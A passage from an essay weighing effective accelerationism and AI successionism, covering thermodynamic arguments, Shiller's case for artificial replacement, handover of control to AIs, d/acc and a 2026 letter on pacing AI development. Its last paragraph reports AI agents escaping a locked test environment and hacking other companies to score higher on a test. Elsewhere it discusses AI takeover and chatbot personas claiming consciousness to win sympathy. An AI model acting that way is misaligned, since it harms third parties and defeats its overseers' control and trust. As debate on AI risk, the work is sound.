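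Even on Earth, dissipation alone explains little. Bare soil turns sunlight into heat about as thoroughly as a tree does, and lifeless Mercury receives roughly as much sunlight in total as the Earth. Life would also be a poor way to produce entropy if that were the goal. Black holes contain vastly more entropy than all the stars, and throwing a colony's food into one would produce more entropy than the colony could by eating it. The post describes a hypothetical civilisation that uses all the energy of the Milky Way and then stops two black holes from merging near an inhabited system. Stopping the merger would prevent more entropy than the civilisation could produce in many billions of years.

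None of this predicts ever greater intelligence. Perunov and colleagues don't discuss intelligence at all, and they suggest their ideas might apply to sand dunes and snowflakes. Jezos and bayeslord argue separately that intelligence will spread because it helps its owners find resources. Intelligence often does help, but brains use a lot of energy, and bacteria have flourished without them for more than three billion years.

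### From what happens to what ought to happen

Even if the physics were right and the universe did tend towards larger and cleverer civilisations, it wouldn't follow that people ought to help. The philosopher David Hume observed that a conclusion about what ought to be needs at least one premise about what ought to be. The missing premise here is that people should promote whatever the universe tends towards, and few would accept it once they saw what else it implied. A reader of the e/acc notes imagined, for example, a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body return its nutrients to the soil.

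England's own research contains a milder example. In *Emergent order from mixed chaos at low temperature*, Chvykov and England (2025) simulated five systems, including a ball bouncing on a vibrating plate. Each settled into regular motion when it was losing a little energy to cold surroundings. They suggest that ridges across dirt roads may form in the same way, as wheels fall into a regular bounce. They propose disrupting this natural tendency towards order, perhaps with an uneven mixture of gravel that would break up the ridges, because drivers would prefer a smooth road.

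Others have drawn the opposite advice from thermodynamics. In 1912, the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald proposed the rule "Waste not free energy; treasure it and make the best use of it." *The Beginning and the End* (2013), which revives the idea, infers that killing people and burning libraries are wrong because both destroy organisation that took a long time to build. Someone who follows Ostwald's rule today might well want caution about any technology that could cause such destruction on a larger scale. Both sides accept the same physics, so their disagreement about speed must come from values they did not get from it.

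Supporters of e/acc answer Hume by arguing that people get their values from their culture, and that cultures compete. Cultures that make their members more numerous and powerful will spread, and the rest will die out. On this view, the values that survive in the long run will favour growth, and what people think they ought to do will converge on what thermodynamics makes likely.

This prediction is doubtful. The Amish restrict their use of technology and double in number about every twenty years, while many of the countries that develop it fastest have too few births to replace their populations. Even if the prediction is true, it doesn't answer Hume. It would explain why people come to believe that growth is good, but a belief can spread for reasons unrelated to its truth. For example, slavery would still be wrong if a culture that enslaved its neighbours outgrew a peaceful one.

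Using survival as the test of a value system also undermines the policy that this test was meant to support. A value system that leads its followers to extinction fails the test completely, so people who accept the test should want to know how dangerous a technology is before they build it.

### Why push?

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* compares the supposed will of the universe to gravity. A person who is falling can't choose whether to obey gravity. If growth were a law like that, nobody would need to join a movement to promote it, and no regulator could slow it. If it is only a tendency that people can strengthen or resist, they need a reason to strengthen it other than the tendency itself.

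Safety researchers and regulators consist of the same matter as accelerationists and obey the same physical laws, so their efforts are as much a part of the process as hers are when an accelerationist promotes growth. She could respond that the process works through people's efforts, as evolution works through animals that struggle to stay alive, and that promoting growth is her part in it. But the same reasoning would support the people who try to slow technology down. If the universe has a will, it produced both groups, so she can't tell from what the universe does which of them to join.

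She may think that growth is good in itself, and it is easy to see why. For most of history, societies that used more energy could also heat their homes, feed their children and treat their sick. Energy use was therefore a good sign that people had what they valued, and it is much easier to measure than happiness. But it is a mistake to keep pursuing higher energy use when it no longer indicates those benefits. An LED bulb gives the same light as an old filament bulb for about a sixth of the power, so changing back would use more energy without giving more light. A commenter on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* recalls the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's complaint that managers counted the lines of code a programmer produced, when they should have counted them as "lines spent".

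This objection works against anyone who treats energy use as the goal. Jezos and bayeslord may not, since they write of converting free energy "to utility" and want the result to be conscious. Another commenter also saw a difficulty with the objection. If energy is spent on computing, and computing on pleasant experiences, one can still ask what the experiences are for, and it isn't obvious where the questions should stop. Perhaps a determined accelerationist could stop at growth and regard love, friendship and the wish to survive as distractions. That wouldn't be a logical error, but she could no longer say that physics had shown her to be right. Most people also have better reason to trust their attachment to their friends than a theory that tells them to give it up.

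### Growth needs something to grow

Someone who values growth alone doesn't contradict herself, and she may be willing to take larger risks than other people. Suppose that civilisation can grow by 3% a year with a 0.1% yearly chance of destruction, or by 5% with a 1% chance. Its chance of surviving a century is 90% on the slower path and 37% on the faster one, but if it survives on the faster path, it will be more than 130 times its present size. If destruction counts as a size of zero, the expected size after a century is about 48 times the present size on the faster path and 17 times on the slower one. If expected size is all that matters to her, she should choose the faster path.

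She still has to consider the risk before choosing. If the bold path carried a 3% yearly chance of destruction, the expected size after a century would be only about six times today's, and she should take the cautious path. Her policy depends on the probability of catastrophe, so it isn't unconditional acceleration.

Her willingness to take risks also has a time limit. If humanity's energy use grew 3% a year, it would exceed the output of every star in the Milky Way in under 2,000 years, but light takes roughly 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Exponential growth must therefore stop fairly soon, and after that the total depends mostly on how much of the cosmos civilisation reaches and how long it lasts. This gives her the same reason as the utilitarians in Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" to put safety far ahead of speed. Because she has given up human welfare as her goal, she has reason to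 wait longer than Andreessen's dying patients could.

Valuing growth for its own sake changes which outcomes count as catastrophes. Someone with this value would lose nothing if AI replaced humanity and kept growing. (Whether anyone else should be content with that depends on what the AI's existence would be worth.) But she would lose everything if a war or an engineered plague killed everyone, or if the AI that took over had goals that required no further growth. The same is true of someone who values intelligence for its own sake.

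### Acceleration whatever follows

A climber who climbs for the sake of climbing still checks her rope, because a fall would end the climbing. She could reasonably skip the check only if she valued the next move and nothing after it. An accelerationist with that attitude values speeding technology up now, and doesn't care how much growth, or even acceleration, there will be in total. A catastrophe can't defeat her aim, because she will already have achieved it.

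This is the only version of accelerationism that fully escapes the self-defeat argument, and it has the same structure as some familiar moral views. A person may refuse to lie even when one lie today would prevent five tomorrow. He thinks he mustn't lie, whatever the effect on the total number of lies, so showing that his refusal leads to more lies doesn't refute him.

Someone who holds this position, though, has to give up nearly every argument that accelerationists use. She can't appeal to the patients whom a delay would kill, the asteroids that an advanced civilisation could deflect or the rival who might win the race, because all of these concern what happens afterwards. She must prefer a year of record-breaking progress that ends in extinction to a million years of slightly slower progress. She will also find it hard to persuade anyone. Someone who refuses to lie can say that a lie wrongs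 the person who hears it, but if nobody's welfare counts, it is difficult to say whom a slower rate of invention would wrong.

Land seems the most likely to accept these costs, because he describes a process that grows in order to grow. But he doesn't seem to be telling people to do anything. Xenogothic's *How Green Was My Velocity* (2019) records his Twitter account's reply to an essay that tried to enlist accelerationism for green politics, which said that accelerationism was meant to "raze all of this moral exhortation". If he wants to abolish exhortation, he can hardly exhort others to accelerate. Jezos and bayeslord do recommend acceleration, but they want life and intelligence to last. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* warns that systems which stop adapting disappear, which is a reason to accelerate only for those who want to survive. Some of the movement's anonymous followers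 may value acceleration whatever its consequences. If so, the slogan "accelerate or die" doesn't fit their view, because it gives survival as the reason to accelerate.

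## Would AI successors make up for the loss of humanity?

People who promote AI usually talk about what it will do for human beings, such as curing their diseases, doing their chores and making them rich. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to receive these benefits, even if the AI survives.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was making the usual case when he wrote that his company wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not to replace them. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* contrasts this with a 2017 blog post in which he predicted that humans would be the first species "to design our own descendants". Humans might merge with their machines, he thought, or they might be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.)

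Most people would call the second outcome a catastrophe. Successionists, who welcome AI as humanity's replacement, think it could be a success, because AIs might enjoy the future in our place.

### Why some people welcome a successor

Sutton, who thinks succession is inevitable, also gives reasons to welcome it. He told Patel that the universe has gone through great stages: dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and living things are now making designed minds. Parents can produce an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works, but designers who did know could change a mind on purpose, and the minds they made could design others. In *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) urged people to embrace this step with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

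The next stage of a process isn't always an improvement, so this history doesn't give people a reason to be proud. Sutton's remarks about kinship are more promising. He told Patel that people can choose to see AIs as offspring whose achievements they celebrate, or as strangers who horrify them. Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis. Sutton answered that he is open to change because humanity's record is poor. But a bad situation can get worse, and Patel pointed out that a Russian who disliked the tsar still had good reason to ask what would replace him.

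The economist Robin Hanson thinks AIs are literally our descendants. In Overcoming Bias' *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he defines a thing's descendants as later things that inherit its features and its tendency to pass them on. Features can pass through culture as well as genes, so a novel that inspires similar novels has descendants. AIs inherit much more of human culture than a novel does. Hanson adds that evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants, even very different ones, and to be wary of rivals who live alongside them.

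A reader objected that people rarely care about descendants as such, because they love particular people. Hanson's definition also seems too broad to settle a moral question. By that definition, a violent cult that copies an earlier one is its descendant. An AI that had absorbed all of human culture could still use what it learned to get rid of humans, and it would share the planet with them for a while, as a rival does.

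Dan Faggella, an AI entrepreneur who hosts a podcast on these questions, thinks the purpose of building advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor", which implies that some successors would be unworthy. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, he told the Wall Street Journal that creatures with opposable thumbs won't be the "eternal locus of all moral value".

By 2026, successionists, who want AI to replace humanity, had their own invitation-only symposium. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel reports that former congressman Brad Carson protested there that AI could be "just a tool for us". She remarks that this would be a normal thing to say in most circles. Samuel herself calls for a new humanism before the successionists win.

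### Shiller's argument

The philosopher Derek Shiller gives the most careful argument that AI successors would make up for the loss of humanity. His paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* starts from two assumptions. The first is that people will be able to create artificial minds that are like natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for love. The second is that it will be fairly easy to leave out humanity's worst traits. Evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors survive, whether or not it made them happy, so we age, want things we can't have and treat each other cruelly. Designers of artificial minds wouldn't have to copy these traits.

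1. If people can greatly improve the welfare of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
2. Artificial creatures could have much better lives than humans and use fewer resources.
3. Resources are finite, so those that go to humans can't also support artificial creatures.
4. The human species could die out gradually without much cost to anyone now alive.
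5. People should therefore bring the human race to an end and leave its resources to artificial successors.

A well-known puzzle explains why the first premise refers to who will exist. Suppose a country burns cheap coal for a century. The policy affects where people work and whom they meet, and so which children they have. The people who later suffer from the damaged climate can't say that a cleaner policy would have made them better off, since they would never have existed. Most people still think the policy is wrong. Shiller argues that if it is wrong to choose a worse-off population for a small gain, it is hard to see why there should be no reason to choose a better-off population at a small sacrifice. He adds that nearly every large policy does both good and harm in the distant future, so hardly any would be permissible if only the harm counted.

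To see the effect of the second and third premises, suppose a human life is worth 6 and uses 10 units of resources, while an artificial life is worth 9 and uses 2. Then 1,000 units could support 100 humans, whose lives would be worth 600 in total, or 500 artificial creatures, whose lives would be worth 4,500. Someone who cares only about the average value of a life would also prefer the artificial population, by 9 to 6.

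Shiller proposes replacing humanity gradually, and he rules out force and suicide. Each generation could have fewer children than the last, though people who wanted children could still have them. The final humans would have their artificial progeny for company. Shiller calls replacement "the good and decent thing", but doesn't insist that it is a duty.

He considers the objection that struggle and imperfection give human lives their depth, and replies that, if so, designers could build in the right amount of imperfection. He adds that it would be remarkable if humans had ended up with exactly the best amount of misery by luck, and that nobody teaches children to mismanage money so that they will enjoy being solvent later. He answers those who would rather improve humans that building a good mind from scratch is probably easier than repairing a complicated one, and that even perfected humans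 would need food and space.

This second reply depends on engineering that nobody has done yet. Medicine may remove the miseries of old age before anyone knows how to build a happy machine. Shiller accepts that readers can treat his argument's conclusion as evidence against one of its assumptions. He finds it very reasonable to doubt that artificial minds are possible, or that people could ever know they had created one.

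### What would a successor need?

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes two futures in which powerful AI outlasts humanity, of which he could accept only the first. In the first, AIs have recognisable hopes and quarrels. They settle the galaxy, make art that humans couldn't understand and build monuments to great robots of the past. In the second, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It isn't conscious, and it studies physics only to improve production.

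Consciousness is the most important difference between the two stories. If nobody in the universe can feel anything, it is hard to see how anything could go well or badly for anyone. Alexander hopes that any system clever enough to outcompete people will be conscious, but he sees no guarantee. The cosmologist Martin Rees made consciousness the condition for giving way to AI in his episode of Faggella's podcast, titled *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*.

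Some philosophers think that unconscious successors might still be worth having. Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça (2024) proposed artificial successors as insurance in case a pandemic or runaway climate change destroys humanity. They regard extinction as a tragedy and don't want to bring it about. They also suggest that a successor could continue a person's mental life without having any experiences. Erler explains how this might work in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on their article. On one view of personal identity, a person survives as long as later mental states are connected in the right way to earlier ones, through memories, beliefs and desires. If a machine could have such states without feeling anything, people might outlive their species as unconscious machines. And if knowledge, skill and achievement are good for a person even when she doesn't experience them, such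 survival might be good for her.

Erler doubts that AI successors would make up for the loss of humanity. He asks how many people would choose extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, completely unaware of what they were doing, even if in that time they finished a great novel that no one would ever consciously read. He also sees little value in a world full of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, that keep advancing science and culture with nobody aware of it. His view seems right, though someone who values knowledge for its own sake could consistently disagree. For most people, the reasons to create successors would be much stronger if the successors were conscious.

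It may be hard to find out whether AI successors are conscious. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit describes two opposite pressures on what AIs say about themselves. Chatbot personas that claim to be conscious can win sympathy, attention and money from their users, which helps them spread. But companies often instruct their models to deny being conscious. An AI's own statements are therefore poor evidence either way. If people relied on them, they could hand the world to machines that talked about feelings but had none.

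Conscious successors could also be miserable. A civilisation of AIs that suffered as they worked would meet Rees's condition but be worse than an empty universe. Shiller avoids this problem by assuming that the successors will have excellent lives, but a company that trains AI to be useful has no particular reason to make it happy.

Alexander also wants a successor to consist of distinct individuals. Millions of copies of a model can already run at once, but he isn't sure whether many of them working together would be more like a nation or a single mind. A reader of *Alignment and succession* considered a future in which a copy of one model, Claude 3 Opus, has replaced every human. The reader thought anyone who preferred this would be crazy, because the system couldn't sustain itself. A successor that breaks down after a few years would leave nearly all of the future empty.

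Art and curiosity might disappear too. Any ambitious AI would need to do some science, but Alexander suspects that people make music because of accidental features of the human brain, and that much art comes from wanting to impress others. Developers who trained an AI ruthlessly towards one goal might remove such habits as wasteful.

It is less clear that successors must continue human culture. If people learned of a distant planet of happy, inventive creatures, they wouldn't think the creatures' lives worthless just because none of them had heard of Shakespeare. Continuity may matter more to the humans who precede the successors. The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that people's lives could have more meaning if human-like lives, even artificial ones, carried on after them. A historian, for instance, might be glad to know that someone would still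 read her books.

Some people hope to avoid the question by merging with AI, so that the successors would be us. Alexander thinks this is unlikely to happen by default. Surgeons could implant swords and guns in people's arms, but nobody wants that. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a grandmaster working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but now the grandmaster adds nothing. He expects that by the time anyone can combine a brain with an AI, the human part will be a handicap.

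### Who would have to make way?

Even if AI successors were conscious, happy and creative, they would be inheriting a planet where eight billion people still live. Alexander imagines a fleet of advanced aliens coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes of their own, and humans have found a computer virus that would stop them. He bets that even Larry Page, the Google co-founder who has called digital life the "desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, would use the virus. An invader's talents don't cancel people's rights to life, liberty and property.

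Shiller could agree, because he doesn't want anyone to be forced. But a voluntary succession might never be complete, because some families would go on having children. The likely result would be a smaller human population living beside the machines. That is much less alarming than extinction, and it has little in common with the disasters critics of acceleration fear.

Alexander has since distinguished succession from a milder proposal. In *Against Against Handover*, he uses "true successionism" for the view that AIs should take over at the expense of humans, whom they might kill, and calls it "very bad". He uses "handoverism" for the view that people should put their own interests first, but that trustworthy AIs in positions of power may serve those interests best. He asks why, if robots can collect rubbish more safely than people, they shouldn't also write better laws. Those laws would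 be for people, so there would still be humans to benefit from this future.

AI companies now face the question of whether to hand control over to AIs. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, has disavowed handover, and that another researcher, Boaz Barak, wants humans to stay in control by using AIs to monitor other AIs. Mowshowitz thinks the companies' only workable alternative to handover is not to build superintelligence. A handover could become a succession if the AIs in charge stopped serving people, who might then be unable to remove them.

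Kulveit argues that succession would be illegitimate. Most people want their children to inherit the future, he says, so successionists could achieve their goal only by force or trickery. He also argues that people alive today have no right to choose extinction on behalf of everyone who might come after them and against the wishes of their ancestors. The appeal to ancestors is weaker than the rest, since people rightly ignore many of their ancestors' wishes.

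### Is humanity valuable in itself?

Someone might regret the end of humanity even if nobody died early and the successors were happier than people had ever been. *Why I am not a successionist* takes this position and states a preference for a future in which our actual descendants spread to other planets, even if they do so more slowly and with less total welfare than AIs would.

The philosopher Johann Frick offers a general reason for such a preference in his article "On the Survival of Humanity". He thinks humanity has a value of its own, in addition to the value of each person's life, and that this gives people a reason to preserve it. Similarly, a linguist may see the disappearance of a language as a loss even if its last speakers would be no worse off speaking Spanish.

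Shiller considers a related argument, that people should preserve humanity for the sake of diversity, as they preserve gorillas and giant pandas. He replies that artificial creatures could be far more varied than people are, and that if the species itself is valuable, a few small communities of humans would be enough to keep it going. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that humans must always dominate the planet, but it doesn't justify extinction, because those communities would have to survive, and few of the catastrophes that people fear from AI would leave them alive.

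Successionists often suspect that such attachments are a prejudice. At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, Page accused him of being a "specieist", someone who favours his own species as a racist favours his own race. Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human. Shiller similarly warns that creatures attached to their own existence are likely to judge the question unfairly.

In his essay "The Human Prejudice", the philosopher Bernard Williams rejected the comparison between favoring humans and racism. He observed that racists usually feel a need to invent some further reason for their contempt, such as the stupidity of the people they despise, but people openly give the fact that someone is human as a reason to help her. He also imagined wise and benevolent aliens who come to think that the world would be better without us. Williams thought the only question left for a human tempted to agree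 with them was "Which side are you on?"

Williams shows that loyalty to humanity is an ordinary and respectable part of how people think, but he doesn't show that it should outweigh everything else, and people have been openly loyal to bad causes. A man who refuses to let AIs kill his family needn't think that human pain matters more than an AI's. He could object equally to human invaders, and Alexander asks whether anybody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. The charge of bias is more serious against someone who compares two populations that don't exist yet, agrees that the artificial one would be much happier, and still prefers the human one. She may be entitled to her preference, as parents are entitled to want children of their own, but she can't expect an impartial observer to share it.

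People can also have duties to AIs without being obliged to let AIs replace them. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton has argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves. If such systems can suffer, he is right, but a slave's right to freedom doesn't require the owner to die.

Kulveit thinks successionism spreads partly because it relieves a discomfort among people who build AI. They want to see themselves as heroes, he suspects, yet most of them know the argument that their work could end in disaster. If replacing humanity is a noble achievement, people who help bring it about are on the right side of history. One reader answered that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before replying to their arguments, and that someone could write a very similar essay about people who fear AI. The objection is fair. Kulveit's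 account may explain why the idea is popular among programmers, but it doesn't show whether Shiller's premises are true.

Another of Kulveit's criticisms is more useful because it concerns the argument itself. He accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then acting as if they had established the much bolder claim that the successions likely to happen if nobody intervenes are good. Shiller's article, for example, supports only the modest claim. He assumes that designers will be able to give their creations whatever traits they choose, but a system that escapes its designers' control almost by definition lacks the traits they wanted.

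### How much does a catastrophe cost a successionist?

A simple calculation shows how far the prospect of successors reduces the loss. Call the value of a long human future 1. Suppose that AI replaces humanity in a disaster. Let w be the probability that the resulting AIs have lives of any value, and v the value of their future if they do, as a fraction of the human one. The expected value of what remains is w·v, so the expected loss is

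1 − w·v.

If w is 0.5 and v is 0.8, the disaster loses 60% of the value of the future. Someone who accepts these numbers should fear it a little more than half as much as someone who thinks AIs could never have value. In the last column of the table, v is 3 to represent a view like Shiller's, that successors could do much better than humans.

| Chance that the successors have value (w) | v = 0.5 | v = 0.8 | v = 1 | v = 3 |
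|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% lost | 92% lost | 90% lost | 70% lost |
| 50% | 75% lost | 60% lost | 50% lost | 50% gained |
| 90% | 55% lost | 28% lost | 10% lost | 170% gained |

The value of w depends mainly on facts about minds and machines, but v also depends on what a person cares about. Someone who shares Frick's view of humanity might set v at 0.5 where Shiller would set it at 3, even if the two agreed about every detail of the successors' lives.

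The more of the lost value AI successors would recover, the more added risk is acceptable. If a catastrophe would do fifty times as much harm as speed does good, the limit on added risk is two percentage points. If successors would recover 40% of the value, the harm would fall to thirty times the benefit, and the limit would rise to about 3.3 points. The limit disappears only if w·v, the expected fraction of the value that successors would recover, reaches 1. If v is 3, then w, the chance that the successors have value, must be at least one in three.

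These figures are too favorable to the successionist for two reasons. First, some catastrophes would leave no successors, for instance if an engineered plague killed everyone before machines could maintain themselves. If a third of possible catastrophes left none, a w of 0.5 and a v of 0.8 would give an expected loss of 73% instead of 60%. Second, the calculation treats a worthless successor as the worst result, but successors could be worse than worthless. If there were also a 10% chance of successors whose suffering was half as bad as a human future would be good, the expected loss would rise by another five percentage points, or slightly less if some catastrophes left no successors.

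In the last column of the table, an even chance of a successor three times as good as humanity is better than a certain human future. This does not justify ignoring risk, because w depends on how the succession comes about. Alexander thinks that AIs willing to kill humanity would be less superior than they supposed, and a violent takeover is evidence of bad character in a successor. Suppose w is 0.9 for a successor that people design carefully and test for consciousness, and only 0.2 for one that seizes power. With v at 3, the careful succession is worth 2.7, the human future 1 and the takeover 0.6. Someone with these beliefs should want a careful succession, but prefer no succession to a violent one. She has more to lose from a botched attempt than someone who never wanted a successor, because she compares it with 2.7 rather than 1.

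She should also be patient. The formula for an acceptable delay, which earlier gave about 11 million years for one percentage point of safety, applies to her too. If waiting would raise the chance of a worthwhile successor from 50% to 51%, and the successor's future would last a billion years, she should be willing to wait nearly 20 million years. The delay is longer because one point is a larger share of 50% than of 90%. As before, the figure is an upper limit.

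Waiting also keeps more options open, because a surviving humanity can still create successors, while an inferior successor is unlikely to bring humanity back. Kulveit, who thinks succession is a dangerous idea, accepts that a much wiser human civilisation might one day choose it after long reflection. He adds that nobody yet understands consciousness or value well enough to know what replacing humanity would destroy. A successionist can accept all of this and conclude only that succession should wait.

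The insurance argument doesn't justify hurry either. *Why I am not a successionist* concedes that if extinction were nearly inevitable, it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor. But having insurance against a disaster doesn't justify making the disaster more likely, and this insurance might fail. Erler points out that a rogue superintelligence could take the computing power that the intended successors needed. He adds that if people had a friendly AI strong enough to prevent that, they could probably use it to save humanity. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that the rogue AI might itself be a tolerable successor. Erler thinks this unlikely, since in the usual scenarios it would be an unconscious tool pursuing a badly chosen goal.

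Faggella's interest in governance fits this reasoning. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* reports his view that there should be the right amount of AI regulation, which commits him to very little. But his podcast has a series on governing AGI that covers which kinds of posthuman intelligence deserve to steer the future. The first episode, *Sébastien Krier*, is an interview with a policy strategist at Google DeepMind, and in a later one, *Aza Raskin*, the guest discusses why AGI demands new global coordination. The guests' opinions aren't necessarily his, but someone who thought that any successor would do, and the sooner the better, would have little reason to hold a dozen conversations about governance.

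Sutton is more suspicious of control. In the abstract of his 2026 talk, he warns against centralised control based on fear or safety and recommends decentralised cooperation. But he also told Patel that change should be voluntary. These wishes can conflict. If one laboratory is about to release a system that could displace everyone, the change will stay voluntary only if somebody can stop the laboratory.

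## Which pro-technology policies do take risk into account?

A government can stop one laboratory and still let technology as a whole advance. Many people who want fast progress, and accept that a catastrophe would defeat its purpose, would speed up some inventions and hold back others, or allow the dangerous ones only on certain conditions. They disagree about which inventions are dangerous, and even more about whom to trust with the decision.

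### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development favours protective inventions over dangerous ones. On this view, the order in which they arrive can matter more than the overall pace. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) gives the example of long-range missiles. How much danger they pose may depend on whether engineers develop an effective missile shield before or after many countries have them.

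Biology is a more hopeful case. Suppose that a cheap tool for engineering deadly viruses will exist in 10 years, and that good protection will take 20. The protection might be sewage monitoring that detects a new virus within days and vaccines that factories can produce within weeks. Suppose also that the hazard rate is 0.5% a year while people have the tool but not the protection, and zero at other times.

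| Policy | Tool arrives | Protection arrives | Years exposed | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Year 10 | Year 20 | 10 | 95.1% |
| Everything twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 10 | 5 | 97.5% |
| Only the tool twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 20 | 15 | 92.8% |
| The tool held back five years | Year 15 | Year 20 | 5 | 97.5% |
| Only the protection twice as fast | Year 10 | Year 10 | 0 | 100% |

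Speeding everything up helps here, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner would predict, but speeding up only the protection helps more. It also doesn't delay anything, so an accelerationist has little reason to object. Holding the tool back is harder for an accelerationist to accept, because the same tool might also help researchers cure diseases.

Such a policy does not require a world authority. Research funders can move money towards vaccines and detection, governments can make DNA manufacturers screen their orders, and journals can decline to print certain methods. But all of them have to guess what a line of research will lead to, and they will sometimes guess wrong.

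Protective and dangerous knowledge also overlap. Nielsen mentions researchers who accidentally made mousepox much deadlier, and later work that overcame vaccination in mice. Somebody who learns how a virus escapes a vaccine can use that knowledge to improve the vaccine or to make the virus more dangerous. The mathematician John von Neumann, whom Nielsen quotes, thought it "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". That is a fair warning about much of biology, but "never" seems too strong, since sewage monitoring is of little use to an attacker.

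The most worrying possibility Nielsen raises is a "dominant" recipe for ruin, meaning cheap and simple instructions for causing a catastrophe that would be extremely difficult to defend against. In the table, protection would never arrive, so searching for it faster would achieve nothing. People could only suppress the research that leads to the recipe, and they would have to recognise that research before anyone finished it.

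### Favouring defence

Buterin's d/acc applies a similar principle but adds a political aim. He set it out in an essay in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen 2023) quotes the essay at length. Buterin shares much of the accelerationists' outlook. He thinks even a decade of delay is very harmful, and he is uneasy about arguments for slowing technology down. But he cares about technology's direction as well as its speed, and he doesn't expect the pursuit of profit alone to lead in the right direction.

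The "d" in d/acc can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. Buterin connects these ideas through the balance between attack and defence. Switzerland is easy to trade with and hard to invade, and he thinks this helped it stay free. If technology made everybody harder to attack, people would have less need for a powerful authority to protect them. This matters to Buterin because he distrusts plans to save the world by giving a small group extreme power and hoping they use it wisely. Bostrom considered universal surveillance as a response to dangerous inventions, but Buterin hopes good enough defences would make it unnecessary.

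In *去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?* (2025), the Chinese translation of a follow-up essay, Buterin lists some of the progress he has in mind, including open-source vaccines, growing interest in clean indoor air, and Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to misleading posts. Private donors and volunteers can support much of this work without anyone's permission.

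Many technologies can be used for both defence and attack. An AI system that finds flaws in software helps a hospital to repair them and a criminal to exploit them. If the hospital has 1,000 computers and repairs 99% of them within a week, the criminal can still attack the other ten. Giving defenders the system a month early would help, but somebody would have to decide who counts as a defender, and that person would hold the kind of power Buterin wants to spread around.

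Buterin has also seen how hard it is for a decentralised system to discourage anything. He advised a scheme that divided money among public projects according to how many people donated to each. He noticed that a completely neutral version would fund both sides of a war, so he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding. Many people hated that idea. D/acc therefore seems better suited to speeding up protective work than to slowing down dangerous work.

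For the second task, his follow-up proposes stronger measures. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025), he would make the developers, deployers and users of AI legally liable for harm, and equip industrial AI hardware for a global "soft pause" that could cut the world's computing power by 90–99%. Such a mechanism would itself concentrate great power, so its safety would depend on who controlled it.

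### Why markets may not supply enough safety

Accelerationists who follow Jezos and bayeslord would ask why markets can't produce the defences if people want them. Nielsen answers that safety is often a public good, which people can enjoy whether or not they have paid for it. Suppose a virus-detection network costs $200 million and is worth $3 to each of 300 million people, or $900 million in total. A company selling subscriptions to it would probably still fail, because everybody would prefer their neighbours to pay.

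Nielsen compares this to pollution, where a price on carbon makes companies pay for damage that would otherwise fall on other people. He notes that Buterin doesn't say which market changes would do the same for dangerous technology. Liability is the most obvious candidate, but no one could enforce it after an extinction, and it works badly for other very large disasters because a company can't lose more than it owns. If a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% yearly risk of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $100 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the danger.

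Markets can also adapt to restrictions once governments impose them. Nielsen observes that people are quite good at giving up dangerous products, such as asbestos and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, even when large industries depend on them. But those products did their harm slowly, and many people survived to recognize it.

### Pacing the frontier of AI

Choosing which technologies to favour is harder when one technology could bring most of the benefits and most of the danger. In 2026, people at the leading AI companies began proposing limits on how fast those companies should improve their own systems.

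On 28 July, employees of these companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reports 1,324 signatures and quotes the letter's central request, that the American government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories worried that AI was speeding up its own development while competition kept every company from slowing down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that they wanted these tools in case a slowdown became necessary. Even someone who thinks the danger is small could sign the letter, since supporting the development of such tools doesn't commit anyone to a particular pace.

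A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident shook even Altman, whom it calls a leading proponent of acceleration. He said it had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

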